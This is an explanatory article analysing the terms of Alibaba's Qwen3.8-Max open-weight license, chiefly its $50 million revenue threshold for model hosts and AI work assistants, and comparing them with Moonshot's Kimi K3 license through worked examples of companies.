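# Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max license and its charge on large commercial service providers

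## What did Alibaba release, and what was reported about payment?

Qwen3.8-Max is a large language model from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. Alibaba began selling it as an online service on August 3, 2026, and nine days later published a version that anyone can download. Most people can use the downloadable version for free under its license. Large companies that sell access to the model, or sell AI work assistants built on it, must make a separate agreement with Alibaba. Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, had put a similar clause in the license of its Kimi K3 model about two weeks earlier.

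### Weights, inference and hosts

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers train the model by using software to adjust these numbers repeatedly until it predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Models read and write in tokens, short pieces of text that in English are often a word or part of one, and companies that sell inference usually charge per million tokens.

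Most customers never handle a model's weights. They send text to the model and receive its answer over the internet through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets one program use another company's software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their leading models this way and keep the weights private. An open-weight model is one whose developer has made the weights available for download, with or without conditions.

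Once a model's weights are public, other companies, called hosts, can run it on their own machines and sell access to it, usually through their own APIs. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the new licenses, lists hosting open models among the core products of Together AI, Fireworks AI and SiliconFlow. The big cloud companies can also host models. A host pays for chips, electricity and engineers, but under a permissive license such as MIT or Apache 2.0 it owes the developer no fee. The developer may then have to compete for customers with companies selling the model it paid to train.

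Once the weights are on a public site, Alibaba has no technical way to recall the copies or switch the model off on someone else's machine. (With its own API, it can meter every token and close an account.) The license gives legal permission to use the model on certain conditions. Someone who ignores the conditions still has a working model but loses that permission and risks a lawsuit. That risk matters most to large companies that advertise what they sell, and Alibaba aimed its conditions at them.

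### Two products under one name

People use the name Qwen3.8-Max for both a downloadable model and a service that Alibaba runs. Strictly, the name belongs to the service. The downloadable model is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B because it has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops the models, describes the service as the official version of the same model with more features in the model card, the page that accompanies the download on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

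| | The download (Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B) | The hosted service (Qwen3.8-Max) |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On the user's or a host's machines | On Alibaba's machines |
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| Thinking | Always on | Optional |
| Context | 262,144 tokens, extensible to 1,010,000 | 1 million tokens by default |
| Alibaba's built-in tools | No | Yes |
| Price | Free for most users; some large sellers need a separate agreement | $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens at launch |

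Thinking here means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Context is the amount of text it can process at once.

The table lists prices for customers outside China. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba charged 12 yuan and 36 yuan inside China at launch. Those prices are slightly lower than the overseas ones. At the overseas rate, a programming job with 500,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens would cost $1.30.

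The differences between the two products matter to anyone who wants to resell the model. A host can extend the context and add its own tools, but it can't turn on image input because the download has no vision component. A customer who needs the model to read screenshots has to go to Alibaba or use a different model.

The names are easy to confuse, partly because of how Alibaba uses them. The benchmark table on the download's page has a column headed Qwen3.8-Max. The download's license is called the Qwen3.8-Max License, although customers who only buy tokens through Alibaba's API don't need a copy of the weights.

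That benchmark table shows why hosts would want the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Qwen reported a score of 67.7 for its model, compared with 64.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These are the developer's own comparisons, and the order changes from test to test, but they put the model in the range of what US companies were then selling.

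### What it takes to run the download

Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many small sub-networks called experts. For each token, it uses 10 experts selected from 512, plus one that always runs, so only 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters, about 4 percent, are active. This greatly reduces computation but saves no memory, because the next token may need different experts and the machine has to keep them all loaded.

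Memory is therefore the obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, 2.4 trillion parameters take up about 4.8 trillion bytes. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running models. According to its deployment guide, *Qwen/Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, the full version takes up 4.45 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes) and needs 24 of Nvidia's B300 data-center chips or 48 of the older H200. Storing each parameter less precisely shrinks the files. An 8-bit version is 2.27 tebibytes and needs 16 B300s or 32 H200s. Even the smallest of the three versions, in Nvidia's 4-bit format, is 1.32 tebibytes and needs 16 H200s or 8 B300s, which is a whole server of the most expensive kind.

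A server's hardware costs the same however busy it is, so the cost per token falls as it handles more requests at once. vLLM's developers tested the 4-bit version on eight chips. With a single request, each chip processed 108 tokens per second. With 128 simultaneous requests, each chip processed 2,170, about twenty times as many, while the speed that each user saw fell from 101 tokens per second to 18. A company with a few hundred employees will seldom have 128 requests running at three in the morning, but a host that pools thousands of customers may well.

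So most people who use the open weights will probably do so on somebody else's machines. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, comes to much the same conclusion, that few teams can serve a model of this size and that the benefit to everyone else will come largely from hosts competing on price. The clause about hosts binds a small number of companies, but most customers who did not buy the model from Alibaba would get it through them.

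### From the preview to the license

Alibaba had never before published the weights of a Max model. From the line's start in January 2025 until August 2026, it offered Max models only through its API and chat app, while releasing the weights of smaller models. noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* lists the most recent closed releases: Qwen3-Max-Preview in September 2025, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview on April 20, 2026, Qwen3.7-Max on May 20, and the preview of Qwen3.8-Max on July 19. Alibaba showed the Qwen3.8-Max preview at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, days after Moonshot made Kimi K3 available.

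At the launch on August 3, Alibaba opened the API and promised to release the weights the following week, along with a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B. News coverage treated this as a change of policy. Lv (2026), in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, discussed it alongside the success DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had already had with open models.

On August 7, Reuters reported that Alibaba planned to ask major users of the model for a share of the revenue they made from it. Deccan Chronicle also ran the article, under the title *Alibaba Plans To Charge Big Users of Its Next Open-Source AI Model*. Reuters cited two people familiar with the plans, who asked for anonymity because the plans were not public. They expected Alibaba to adopt a measure like Moonshot's the following week, but the rate was unclear because discussions were still going on. Reuters noted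 that Alibaba had until then charged for models running on its own cloud and let customers run most of its open models in their own data centers for free.

The weights followed on August 12, according to Qwen's public code repository. The new license came with them. According to Forkast, the license requires a separate agreement from any business that offers Model as a Service (the license's term for selling access to a model) or an AI work assistant, if the business's aggregate revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 consecutive months.

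Alibaba adopted a clause like Moonshot's, as Reuters's two sources had said it would, and in the week they had named. Those sources are still the only evidence for the revenue share, because the license requires companies above the threshold to reach an agreement with Alibaba but sets no fee. Companies would negotiate the price, and Alibaba could ask for a percentage of sales, as the sources expected, or for something else.

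The headline's phrase "Charge big users" is also misleading because it suggests that the charge depends on how heavily a company uses the model. The threshold is based on the whole company's revenue, so a large cloud provider could exceed it on the day it began to offer Qwen3.8-Max, before earning anything from the model. The article's account of Kimi K3 has the same ambiguity. Reuters wrote of anyone selling the model as a service and "generating more than $20 million in annual sales", which refers to the company's total sales but could easily be read as sales of Kimi K3 alone.

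Forkast described the new license as Alibaba abandoning the permissive Apache 2.0 license of earlier releases. That is fair if the comparison is with the smaller Qwen models. But the August release was less restrictive than earlier Max models, which nobody outside Alibaba could download. The right comparison depends on what a host was hoping for.

Alibaba released the small model, Qwen3.8-27B, on August 14 and kept it under Apache 2.0. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 54 gigabytes and fit on one data-center chip. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* presents the model as a way to draw in developers, who build on it for free and "inevitably face the $50 million trigger" when they grow and move up to Max. This is a plausible account of Alibaba's strategy, but "inevitably" is too strong, since a growing company meets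 the trigger only if it sells one of the two kinds of product named in the license and also passes the revenue threshold.

In late August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with all three US cloud companies over hosting Kimi K3 and was seeking up to 30 percent of the resulting revenue, according to China Economic Review's summary, *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The sources, again anonymous, said the talks were at an early stage and might come to nothing. This second report made it more believable that a clause of this kind leads to real negotiations over a percentage, but it is not evidence that any host has agreed to pay Alibaba.

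### Later versions and the closed successor

On September 2 Alibaba updated the hosted service. The new version, qwen3.8-max-0902, improved coding, visual analysis and tool use, and was a new snapshot of the existing model rather than a new family, as Nordqvist reported in *Alibaba updates Qwen3.8 Max as Chinese AI rivals target workplace tools* (2026). The update does not change the August weights that people have already downloaded, so the hosted and downloaded models can diverge further.

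According to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), Alibaba has since replaced its flagship with Qwen4-Max, whose weights are closed. The new model launched on November 16, after a limited preview that began on November 11. Like Qwen3.8-Max, it has 2.4 trillion parameters. It costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Qwen3.8-Max cost at launch. Alibaba also said that the new model uses fewer tokens to complete work, and that the average cost per task on its internal test of office tasks fell from $4.43 to $1.67.

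Stan's article contrasts the closed weights with earlier Qwen flagships, but within the Max line, Qwen3.8-Max is so far the only model without closed weights. On the day of the launch, TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported that small and medium-sized Qwen4 models would follow as open releases. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that one of them, Qwen4-35B-A3B, is now out under Apache 2.0, which lets businesses download, modify and sell it without a separate agreement.

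The successor, Qwen4-Max, cannot be downloaded, so it has no open-weight license to compare with the one from August. A host can run Qwen3.8-Max on its own machines under the August terms, but it would need a private arrangement with Alibaba to host Qwen4-Max, whatever its revenue.

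## Who must make an agreement with Alibaba, and who need not?

A company needs the separate agreement only if it sells model access or an AI work assistant and also took in more than $50 million, together with its affiliates, over a period of 12 consecutive months. A company that meets only one of these conditions can use the weights for free, and so can a company of any size that lets only its own staff use the model.

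Qwen publishes the license as a file alongside the weights. The terms below come from press reports of that file, and the quoted wording comes from a similar license, the Qwen Community License 1.0, which Qwen attached two weeks later to an experimental model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. As Huxiu points out, the Flash-Next license has no revenue threshold. A company in either business needs permission to use Flash-Next commercially even if it earns almost nothing, so the rule for a small host differs between the two licenses.

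| Term | Qwen3.8-Max License, as reported | Qwen Community License 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic permission | Free, similar to MIT | Free, with wording close to MIT |
| Businesses that need an agreement | Model as a Service and AI work assistants | The same two |
| Revenue threshold | More than $50 million in any 12 consecutive months, affiliates included | None |
| Internal use | Exempt | Exempt if nothing reaches third parties |
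| Tools outside the "AI work assistant" class | Single-purpose tools and tools for other fields | The same, plus assistants that are a feature of another kind of product |
| Relaying requests to another host | No report mentions it | Not Model as a Service |
| Products that must show the model's name | Over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | The same figures |
| Fee | None reported | None |

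### The basic permission

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* likens the Community License to MIT, a permissive license. MIT lets people do almost anything with software as long as they keep the copyright notice, and the author accepts no liability. The Community License follows this pattern. It gives anyone the right to copy, modify, distribute and sell the weights, configuration files, inference code and documentation. It also explicitly grants the rights to deploy, host and fine-tune, which the MIT text, written for ordinary software, does not mention.

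Hosting is therefore free by default, and the clause about large sellers is an exception to that. Anyone who passes on a copy has to pass on the license notice too, so a large host gains nothing by getting its files from a small company. Fine-tuning does not help either, because the clause also covers derivative works. (The license does not say whether a smaller model trained on Qwen's answers is a derivative work.)

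Under the Community License, free users get no warranties for the model or its output, and they are responsible for obeying the law and respecting other people's intellectual property. A company that wants a warranty from Alibaba needs a separate contract that provides one.

The terms also seem to be the same everywhere. According to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026), the Max license contains no explicit geographic restrictions, although some people had speculated that it would.

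### Model as a Service

The Community License defines Model as a Service as giving a third party access to a language model's inference or fine-tuning, for example through an API, in a way that lets the third party exercise "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". An ordinary host clearly fits this definition, because its customers send whatever text they like and choose settings such as the maximum answer length.

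A bank whose website uses the model to answer questions about mortgages probably does not fit, because the bank writes the instructions and the customer supplies only a question. But the license does not define "meaningful", and someone typing into a general-purpose chatbot controls much of the input. It is also unclear whether "parameters" means the settings a customer sends with a request or the model's weights. Elsewhere, the license lists "parameters" alongside "weights" among the things people can download.

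Forkast reports that the Max license instead defines the provider as the party that keeps control over inputs or parameters. That definition would be extremely wide and would cover the bank, since nearly every company that builds a product on a model controls something about the inputs. The sister license's version is more likely to be right, because control by the customer distinguishes a host from an ordinary app. Forkast may have reversed the roles.

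The Community License also excludes merely relaying requests to models hosted by other companies. This would exempt a router such as OpenRouter, which a commenter on Hacker News described as a single proxy between the user and many models and providers. If the Max license lacks this exception, it would be less clear whether a router with more than $50 million in revenue needs an agreement, because its customers do control their inputs.

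### AI work assistants

The second kind of business has no counterpart in Moonshot's license for Kimi K3. The Community License defines an AI work assistant as an independent AI product designed mainly for "AI-assisted coding or office productivity". Both Qwen licenses give two Alibaba products as examples: Qoder, a platform on which AI agents write software, and QwenWork, which Qwen calls a one-stop AI working platform. Huxiu infers from these examples that Alibaba does not mind other companies building all sorts of applications on Qwen, but does not want them to use its best weights to build a direct rival to Qoder without paying.

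The exclusions fit that account. eWeek reports that the Max license leaves out certain single-purpose tools and tools that are not for productivity, and Huxiu mentions translation and shopping as examples. The Community License has the same exclusions, with the shopping assistant on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace and the chat feature in its AMap navigation app as examples of assistants for other fields. The Community License also leaves out an assistant that is only a feature of a product with another main purpose. This exclusion would cover a hotel booking system with a chat panel that drafts emails to guests.

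A word processor with an AI panel is harder to classify. The exclusion for features applies only if the product's main purpose is not "AI-assisted coding or office productivity". If "AI-assisted" applies to both coding and office productivity, a word processor has a different main purpose, because people used word processors for decades without AI, and the exclusion covers its AI panel. If "AI-assisted" applies only to coding, a word processor's main purpose is office productivity and the exclusion does not cover the panel. The maker could still argue that a panel inside a larger program is not an "independent" product. A large software company would want this settled in writing before releasing such a product.

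The term "single-purpose" is also unclear. A program that only writes tests for other programs has one purpose, but that purpose is coding. The license treats translation as exempt and Qoder as requiring an agreement, but it gives little guidance on the many products in between.

It is also unclear whether the business that triggers the requirement has to run on Qwen. Under the sister Community License, a company that conducts either kind of business must get a license before using the model "for any commercial purpose", whatever product it uses the model in. Suppose a large cloud company hosts other developers' models and uses Qwen only in the shopping assistant for its own online shop. It sells nobody access to Qwen, and a shopping assistant is not an AI work assistant. Under the Community License's wording, the company would still need permission because it runs a Model as a Service business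 with other models.

Reports of the Max license support both readings. eWeek refers to businesses that operate one of the two services, which fits the wide reading, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* refers to services and assistants built on Qwen3.8-Max, which fits the narrow one. The difference hardly matters for a startup that only hosts models. But it could determine whether a company that sells cloud computing, office software and much else needs a contract with Alibaba for one small project.

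### The $50 million threshold

The reports agree on the revenue figure but differ slightly on which revenue counts toward it. Huxiu says that the license counts the combined revenue of the licensee and its affiliates, from any source. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* could give the impression that only the service's revenue counts. Huxiu's account deserves more weight because its article compares several licenses and distinguishes those that count a product's sales from those that count the whole company's. eWeek and Forkast also refer to the business's "aggregate revenue".

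A company does not need an agreement with Alibaba just because its revenue is high. A retailer with $5 billion in sales can put the model in its shopping assistant for free, as long as it does not also run one of the two kinds of business. 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026), a Chinese news report published five days before the weights came out, said that Alibaba was extending its charges to high-revenue commercial use, but the license turned out to be narrower.

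The test covers any 12 consecutive months, so a company cannot rely on its annual accounts alone. Each month it must add the newest month's revenue to the total and drop the revenue from the same month a year earlier. A host that earns $4 million every month makes $48 million over 12 months, just under the threshold, but one very good January could take it over.

| 12 months ending in | Newest month | Month that drops out | 12-month total |
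|---|---|---|---|
| December | $4 million | $4 million | $48 million |
| January | $7 million | $4 million | $51 million |
| February | $4 million | $4 million | $51 million |
| The following December | $4 million | $4 million | $51 million |
| The following January | $4 million | $7 million | $48 million |

The $7 million January replaces a $4 million month and raises the total to $51 million. The total stays there for a year, even though the host has gone back to earning $4 million a month, because that January remains in the sum until the next January replaces it.

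A rolling test can also cover a company whose annual accounts never show $50 million. Suppose the host earns $5.5 million in one December and the following January, and $4 million in every other month. Each calendar year comes to $49.5 million, but the 12 months from February to that January include both of the higher months and come to $51 million.

Whether a company still needs an agreement after its total falls again is less clear. Read literally, "any" 12 consecutive months includes months long past, so a company that made $60 million in 2023 and has since shrunk to $20 million would still need one. Alibaba may have meant only the most recent 12 months. The reports do not mention a limit on how far back to look, or a way for a company to become exempt again.

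"Affiliates" is also vague because the Community License does not define it. The word usually means companies under common ownership or control. A wholly owned subsidiary of a large group has to count the group's revenue. But a startup with $5 million in sales that is 30 percent owned by a cloud company cannot tell from the word alone whether it must also count the cloud company's billions.

A marketplace that passes most of each payment on to sellers may record the whole payment as revenue or only its commission, depending on the accounting rules that apply to it. For a medium-sized company, the difference could decide whether it must make an agreement with Alibaba.

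### Internal use

The exemption for internal use matters mainly to companies that would otherwise need an agreement, such as a cloud company that sells access to other models and wants its own programmers to use Qwen for free. A company in neither of the two businesses does not need the exemption, however large it is.

eWeek reports the exemption for the Max license in a single sentence. The Community License attaches a condition, which is that the use must not make the model, "its outputs, or its underlying model capabilities" available to any third party. "Outputs" is a surprisingly strict word here. If the cloud company's programmers use Qwen to write code and the code goes into a product, customers receive something that the model produced. On a strict reading the exemption would then cover very little, since much of what people write at a software company ends up with somebody outside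 it.

A more sensible reading is that the company must not offer the model's answers to outsiders as a service. That would serve the purpose of the clause, and most companies will probably read it that way. But the clause doesn't literally say this, so a cautious lawyer would ask Alibaba. The lawyer might also ask whether contractors and sister companies are third parties, because the license doesn't specify that either.

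### Showing the model's name

A separate attribution clause applies to every kind of commercial product. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the clause takes effect above 100 million monthly active users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The Community License uses the same figures and requires such a product to display the model's name prominently in its user interface.

For the rule on showing the name, the revenue that matters is the product's. A company with $10 billion in sales does not have to show the name in an app that earns $1 million a month, although it may need a separate agreement if that app is a coding assistant. A shopping app with 150 million monthly users has to show the name but does not need an agreement, assuming its owner runs neither of the two kinds of business. Showing the name is free and requires no permission, but a company may not want its customers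 to know whose model it uses.

The clause on displaying the model's name suits products with a user interface. A host that sells only an API has no screen where its customers' users would see the name, except perhaps its website. Which name to display is also slightly unclear, because the download and the hosted service have different names.

### Fee, deadline and refusal

The Community License does not specify a fee, a percentage or a way to calculate the charge, but it gives an email address for questions. The reports of the Max license do not mention a price either. According to eWeek, a company above the threshold can either move to Alibaba's own API, at its published price per token, or negotiate directly.

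Under the Community License, a company in either business must obtain a license before it uses the model commercially. There is no revenue threshold, so a company knows from the start whether it needs one. The timing is more awkward under the Max license, because a host can properly start without an agreement at $40 million in revenue and, a year later, pass $50 million with thousands of customers relying on the model. None of the reports mentions a grace period, so it is not clear whether the host may keep serving those customers while it negotiates. The safe course is to start talking to Alibaba well before revenue reaches $50 million.

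The Community License also does not mention a right to refuse, but Qwen can refuse simply by not granting the license a company needs. A large host therefore needs a competitor's permission to offer the model. The text does not require Qwen to answer by a certain date, charge a reasonable price or offer rival hosts the same terms. If the talks fail, the company has no standard fee it can pay instead, so it must do without the model or buy access from Alibaba.

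### Five companies

A Hacker News reader summed up the license well on the day of its release, describing it as free for internal use or for companies with under $50 million a year, with limits above that on serving the model and on coding and productivity agents. The cases below apply these terms to different kinds of companies.

| Company | In one of the two businesses? | Over $50 million in total? | Agreement needed? |
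|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy with $2 billion in revenue, using the model internally | No | Yes | No |
| Host with $30 million in total revenue | Yes | No | No |
| Cloud company with $10 billion in revenue and its first $10,000 of Qwen sales | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding assistant maker with $80 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translation tool company with $80 million | No | Yes | No |

The consultancy needs no agreement, for two reasons. It sells neither model access nor an AI work assistant, and it uses the model internally. The first reason is stronger because a client report drafted with the model's help might count as output that reaches a third party. That doesn't matter as long as the consultancy stays out of those two businesses. If it set up a Qwen server for a client and gave the client's staff an API to it, it would be providing Model as a Service and, with $2 billion in revenue,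 would need an agreement immediately.

The host with $30 million in revenue needs no agreement with Alibaba until its 12-month total passes $50 million, even if all its revenue comes from Qwen. The total includes affiliates' revenue, so a parent company with another $25 million would put the host over the threshold. Many real hosts are smaller. SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as China's largest independent seller of tokens, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, according to its prospectus. Huxiu concludes that in China the thresholds in the new licenses currently affect only much larger platforms, such as those of ByteDance and Baidu.

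The cloud company needs an agreement even though Qwen sales are only one millionth of its revenue. Strictly speaking, it needed one before its first sale. If Alibaba asked for 30 percent, the most that Moonshot is reported to be seeking for Kimi K3, the fee on $10,000 of sales would be $3,000, and the lawyers would cost more. A cloud company would therefore have little reason to offer the model unless it expected substantial sales.

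If the Max license has the same exception for relaying as the Community License, the cloud company might also be able to offer the model by listing it in its marketplace and passing customers' requests to an independent host with less than $50 million in revenue. Neither company would then need an agreement, at least until the extra business pushed the host's revenue over the threshold. Alibaba might not accept this as "mere relaying", particularly if the cloud company also rented machines to the host.

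The coding assistant maker fits the second definition, and its $80 million is over the threshold, provided it actually earned that amount over 12 months. Startups often quote annualized revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. A company that earned $6.67 million last month can advertise $80 million a year. If its monthly revenue has been growing by $0.5 million every month, it earned only about $47 million over the past 12 months and does not yet need an agreement. It will need one next month, when the 12-month total reaches about $53 million.

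The maker could also stop running the weights and buy tokens. If it buys them from Alibaba, it pays Alibaba's price and does not need the download. If it buys them from another host, it is less clear whether the clause applies. The Community License grants rights over copies of the model, and a company that only sends requests to a host has no copy, which suggests that the clause does not apply to it. On that reading, any large coding assistant company could avoid the clause by paying a small host to run the model. Alibaba can use its contracts with large hosts to restrict what they sell to assistant makers, but it has no such contract with a host below the threshold.

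The translation company needs no agreement, despite its $80 million, because both licenses name translation tools among the exclusions. But if it adds email drafting, meeting summaries and a slide maker, the tool will start to look like an office assistant. A translation API for other companies would raise a different problem, because the exclusion for single-purpose tools is part of the definition of an AI work assistant but not of Model as a Service. If customers can send any text and adjust the instructions, the company may be selling access to inference. An API that accepts only a text and a target language gives them much less control and would probably not require an agreement.

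## How does Moonshot's Kimi K3 license differ?

Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 has a lower revenue threshold than Alibaba's, $20 million instead of $50 million, but it applies only to Model as a Service businesses. A model host with $30 million in revenue therefore needs an agreement for Kimi K3 but not for Qwen3.8-Max. A coding assistant company with more than $50 million in revenue usually needs one for Qwen3.8-Max but not for Kimi K3.

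Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, slightly more than Qwen3.8-Max, and its downloadable version accepts images as well as text. According to the blog Interconnected, the model was at first available only through Moonshot's own platform, starting on July 16. Moonshot released the weights on July 27, as Willison (2026) noted that day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. They take up 1.56 terabytes, a little more than the 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-Max, so running them requires a similarly expensive server.

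The license Moonshot AI published with K3's weights is about a page long. It opens with a broad MIT-style permission and then sets conditions. The earlier Kimi K2 license added only an attribution clause to the MIT license, so K3's clause about hosts was new.

| | Kimi K3 License | Qwen3.8-Max License, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | More than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months, affiliates included | More than $50 million, counted the same way |
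| Businesses covered | Model as a Service | Model as a Service and AI work assistants |
| Exclusions | End-user products with the model built into specific features or harnesses; relaying requests to other hosts | Certain single-purpose tools and tools outside productivity |
| What needs the agreement | Any commercial use of the model | Reports differ |
| Exemptions | Internal use; access through Moonshot or its certified inference partners | Internal use |
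| Attribution | "Kimi K3" on products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | The same figures |

### Whose revenue counts

A company needs an agreement with Moonshot only if it meets two conditions. First, the company or one of its affiliates must be in the business of Model as a Service. Second, the company and its affiliates must together have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. Revenue from any source counts, not just revenue from Kimi K3 or hosting, so a group that sells both shoes and model access would have to include its shoe sales.

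News reports, including the one from Reuters, tend to run the two conditions together. Most readers of 凤凰网's summary, for example, would think that only sales of the model count. (The summary also gives the revenue share of up to 30 percent as if it were part of the license, which contains no percentage.)

The attribution clause shows why that reading is wrong. When Moonshot wanted to count a product's own revenue there, it referred to "commercial products or services" with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. It worded the threshold differently. The $20 million figure in both clauses probably adds to the confusion, but the threshold applies to the whole group's annual revenue, while the attribution clause applies to a single product's monthly revenue, equivalent to $240 million a year.

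The mistake makes a large practical difference. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, so a programming job with 500,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens costs $2.25. If only sales of Kimi K3 counted, a host could sell almost 8.9 million such jobs a year before it needed an agreement. Under the actual wording, a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement before it sells any.

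Interconnected correctly interprets the threshold as applying to the company's revenue and calls it "comically low", saying that almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. That claim is easy to believe, though it is a judgment and not a count. A business with steady revenue passes $20 million in 12 months at about $1.67 million a month, whereas passing Alibaba's threshold takes about $4.17 million a month.

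Some hosts fall well below both thresholds, as SiliconFlow did in 2025. A company with less than $20 million in revenue can still run the model, although a user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face discussion page argued that none could because the hardware costs around $1 million. That is a twentieth of $20 million, and a small host can also rent machines. Another comment there points out that the clause counts revenue, not profit. Inference is expensive, so a host could take in $22 million, spend $21 million of it on chips and electricity, and be over the threshold with only $1 million left to pay Moonshot.

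### What counts as Model as a Service

Moonshot's definition of Model as a Service requires the customer to have "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". Alibaba used the same test about a month later in its Community License, which makes it more likely that Forkast reversed the roles in its account of the Max license.

Control over any one of the three is enough. A customer who sends its own text through an API controls the inputs, and a customer who uploads examples for fine-tuning controls the training data.

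A cloud company that only rents out chips probably does not provide Model as a Service, even if a customer uses the chips to run Kimi K3. The customer downloads the weights and runs the inference, and the company supplies the computer. The case is less clear if the company offers a button that installs Kimi K3 on the rented machine and keeps it running. The customer then gets a working API without handling the weights, which is close to what a host sells.

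One of the two things Moonshot excludes from the definition is "end-user products with model capabilities solely embedded within specific features or harnesses". A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and files, and often calls it repeatedly until a job is done. A coding assistant is a model in a harness. This exclusion is the largest difference from Alibaba's license, which puts coding assistants in a separate category and requires an agreement for them above the threshold.

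The word "solely" limits the exclusion. If the maker of a coding assistant also sells an API that lets customers send the model any text, the model's capabilities are no longer available only inside the harness. A general-purpose chatbot is a doubtful case. It is an end-user product, but a plain chat window gives the user nearly as much control over the input as an API does. A company with more than $20 million in revenue would want Moonshot's view before building such a product on Kimi K3.

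The other exclusion is for "mere relaying of requests to models hosted by others", which fits a router such as OpenRouter. Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 on OpenRouter on the day the weights came out. Each provider has to check its own revenue against the threshold, but OpenRouter doesn't need an agreement for the relaying. If a router also began running language models on its own machines for customers, it would be operating a Model as a Service business.

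### Any commercial purpose

A company that meets both conditions must reach an agreement before it uses Kimi K3 or a derivative of it "for any commercial purpose". This is much broader than Interconnected's description of the license, which says it restricts one key type of use, reselling the model as a cloud service. Most hosts will care about that use above all. Running a Model as a Service business helps determine whether a company needs an agreement, but the agreement must cover all of that company's commercial use of Kimi K3.

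The Model as a Service business need not involve Kimi K3 either, since the definition refers to language models in general. Suppose a hotel group with $3 billion in revenue owns a small software company that sells API access to its own language model for $200,000 a year. The group downloads Kimi K3 to answer guests' questions on its booking site. This use is not Model as a Service, because the site is an end-user product with the model built into one feature. But the group still needs an agreement with Moonshot before it puts Kimi K3 on the site, because its affiliate operates a Model as a Service business and the group's revenue is above $20 million.

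Moonshot's exclusion for end-user products doesn't help the hotel group, because it only determines whether a given business counts as Model as a Service. It doesn't make other uses free for a company that also has such a business. Moonshot's wording leaves little doubt about this, but press reports differ on whether Alibaba's Max license works the same way.

The hotel group is an unusual case, but large technology companies with a cloud arm are often in the same position. Even if such a company decided against hosting Kimi K3, it would need the agreement required for hosting to build the model into a search engine or a shopping assistant. Its lawyers also have to know what every affiliate sells, which takes work to find out in a large group.

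The license gives no grace period to a company that grows past $20 million, sets no deadline for Moonshot to reply and does not require Moonshot to grant the agreement. While talks with Moonshot continue, a host past that threshold therefore lacks permission for any commercial use of the downloaded weights, not just for one product.

### Internal use and certified partners

The Kimi K3 license exempts two kinds of use from both the agreement and the attribution clause, whatever the company's revenue. The first is internal use, which Moonshot defines in almost the same words as Alibaba's Community License, including the condition that outputs must not reach third parties.

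The second exemption has no reported counterpart in Alibaba's Max license. It covers any use of the model through "Moonshot AI's official products or certified inference partners". Moonshot's license does not define a certified inference partner, list the partners or explain how a host becomes one. The term most naturally means a host that Moonshot has approved. The hotel group could avoid negotiating by buying tokens from Moonshot or a certified partner instead of running the weights itself.

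Buying tokens this way also removes the duty to show the model's name. A shopping app with 150 million monthly users has to display "Kimi K3" prominently if its owner runs the downloaded weights, but not if the owner buys tokens from Moonshot. Fine-tuning and renaming the downloaded model doesn't remove the requirement, because the clause extends to derivative works.

A small host with $10 million in revenue can sell access to Kimi K3 without asking Moonshot, so it may well have no certification. Its customers then cannot rely on the exemption for customers of certified partners. It is unclear whether they need it, because the license defines a licensee as someone who obtains a copy of the model, and a customer who only sends requests to a host never obtains one. However, the exemption suggests that Moonshot regards sending requests to a host as a use of the model to which the conditions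 can apply, since otherwise it would have had no reason to exempt these customers of certified partners.

Under Alibaba's terms, a large cloud company might avoid needing an agreement by listing a small host's service in its marketplace and passing on the requests. This is less likely to work under Moonshot's terms. Relaying requests would not itself be Model as a Service, but a cloud company that hosts other models already has a Model as a Service business. If relaying requests to Kimi K3 counts as a commercial use, the company needs an agreement unless the small host is a certified partner.

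Customers who use the model through a host also accept that host's terms, which can be stricter than Moonshot's license. Databricks, a US company that sells data and AI software, offers Kimi models and forbids its customers to use the models or their output to build or train anything that competes with them. The Kimi K3 license has no such rule, so a startup that downloads the weights can train a rival model on its output. Databricks describes the Kimi models as a first-party offering on its platform, but that doesn't establish that it is a certified inference partner under the license.

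### The five companies again

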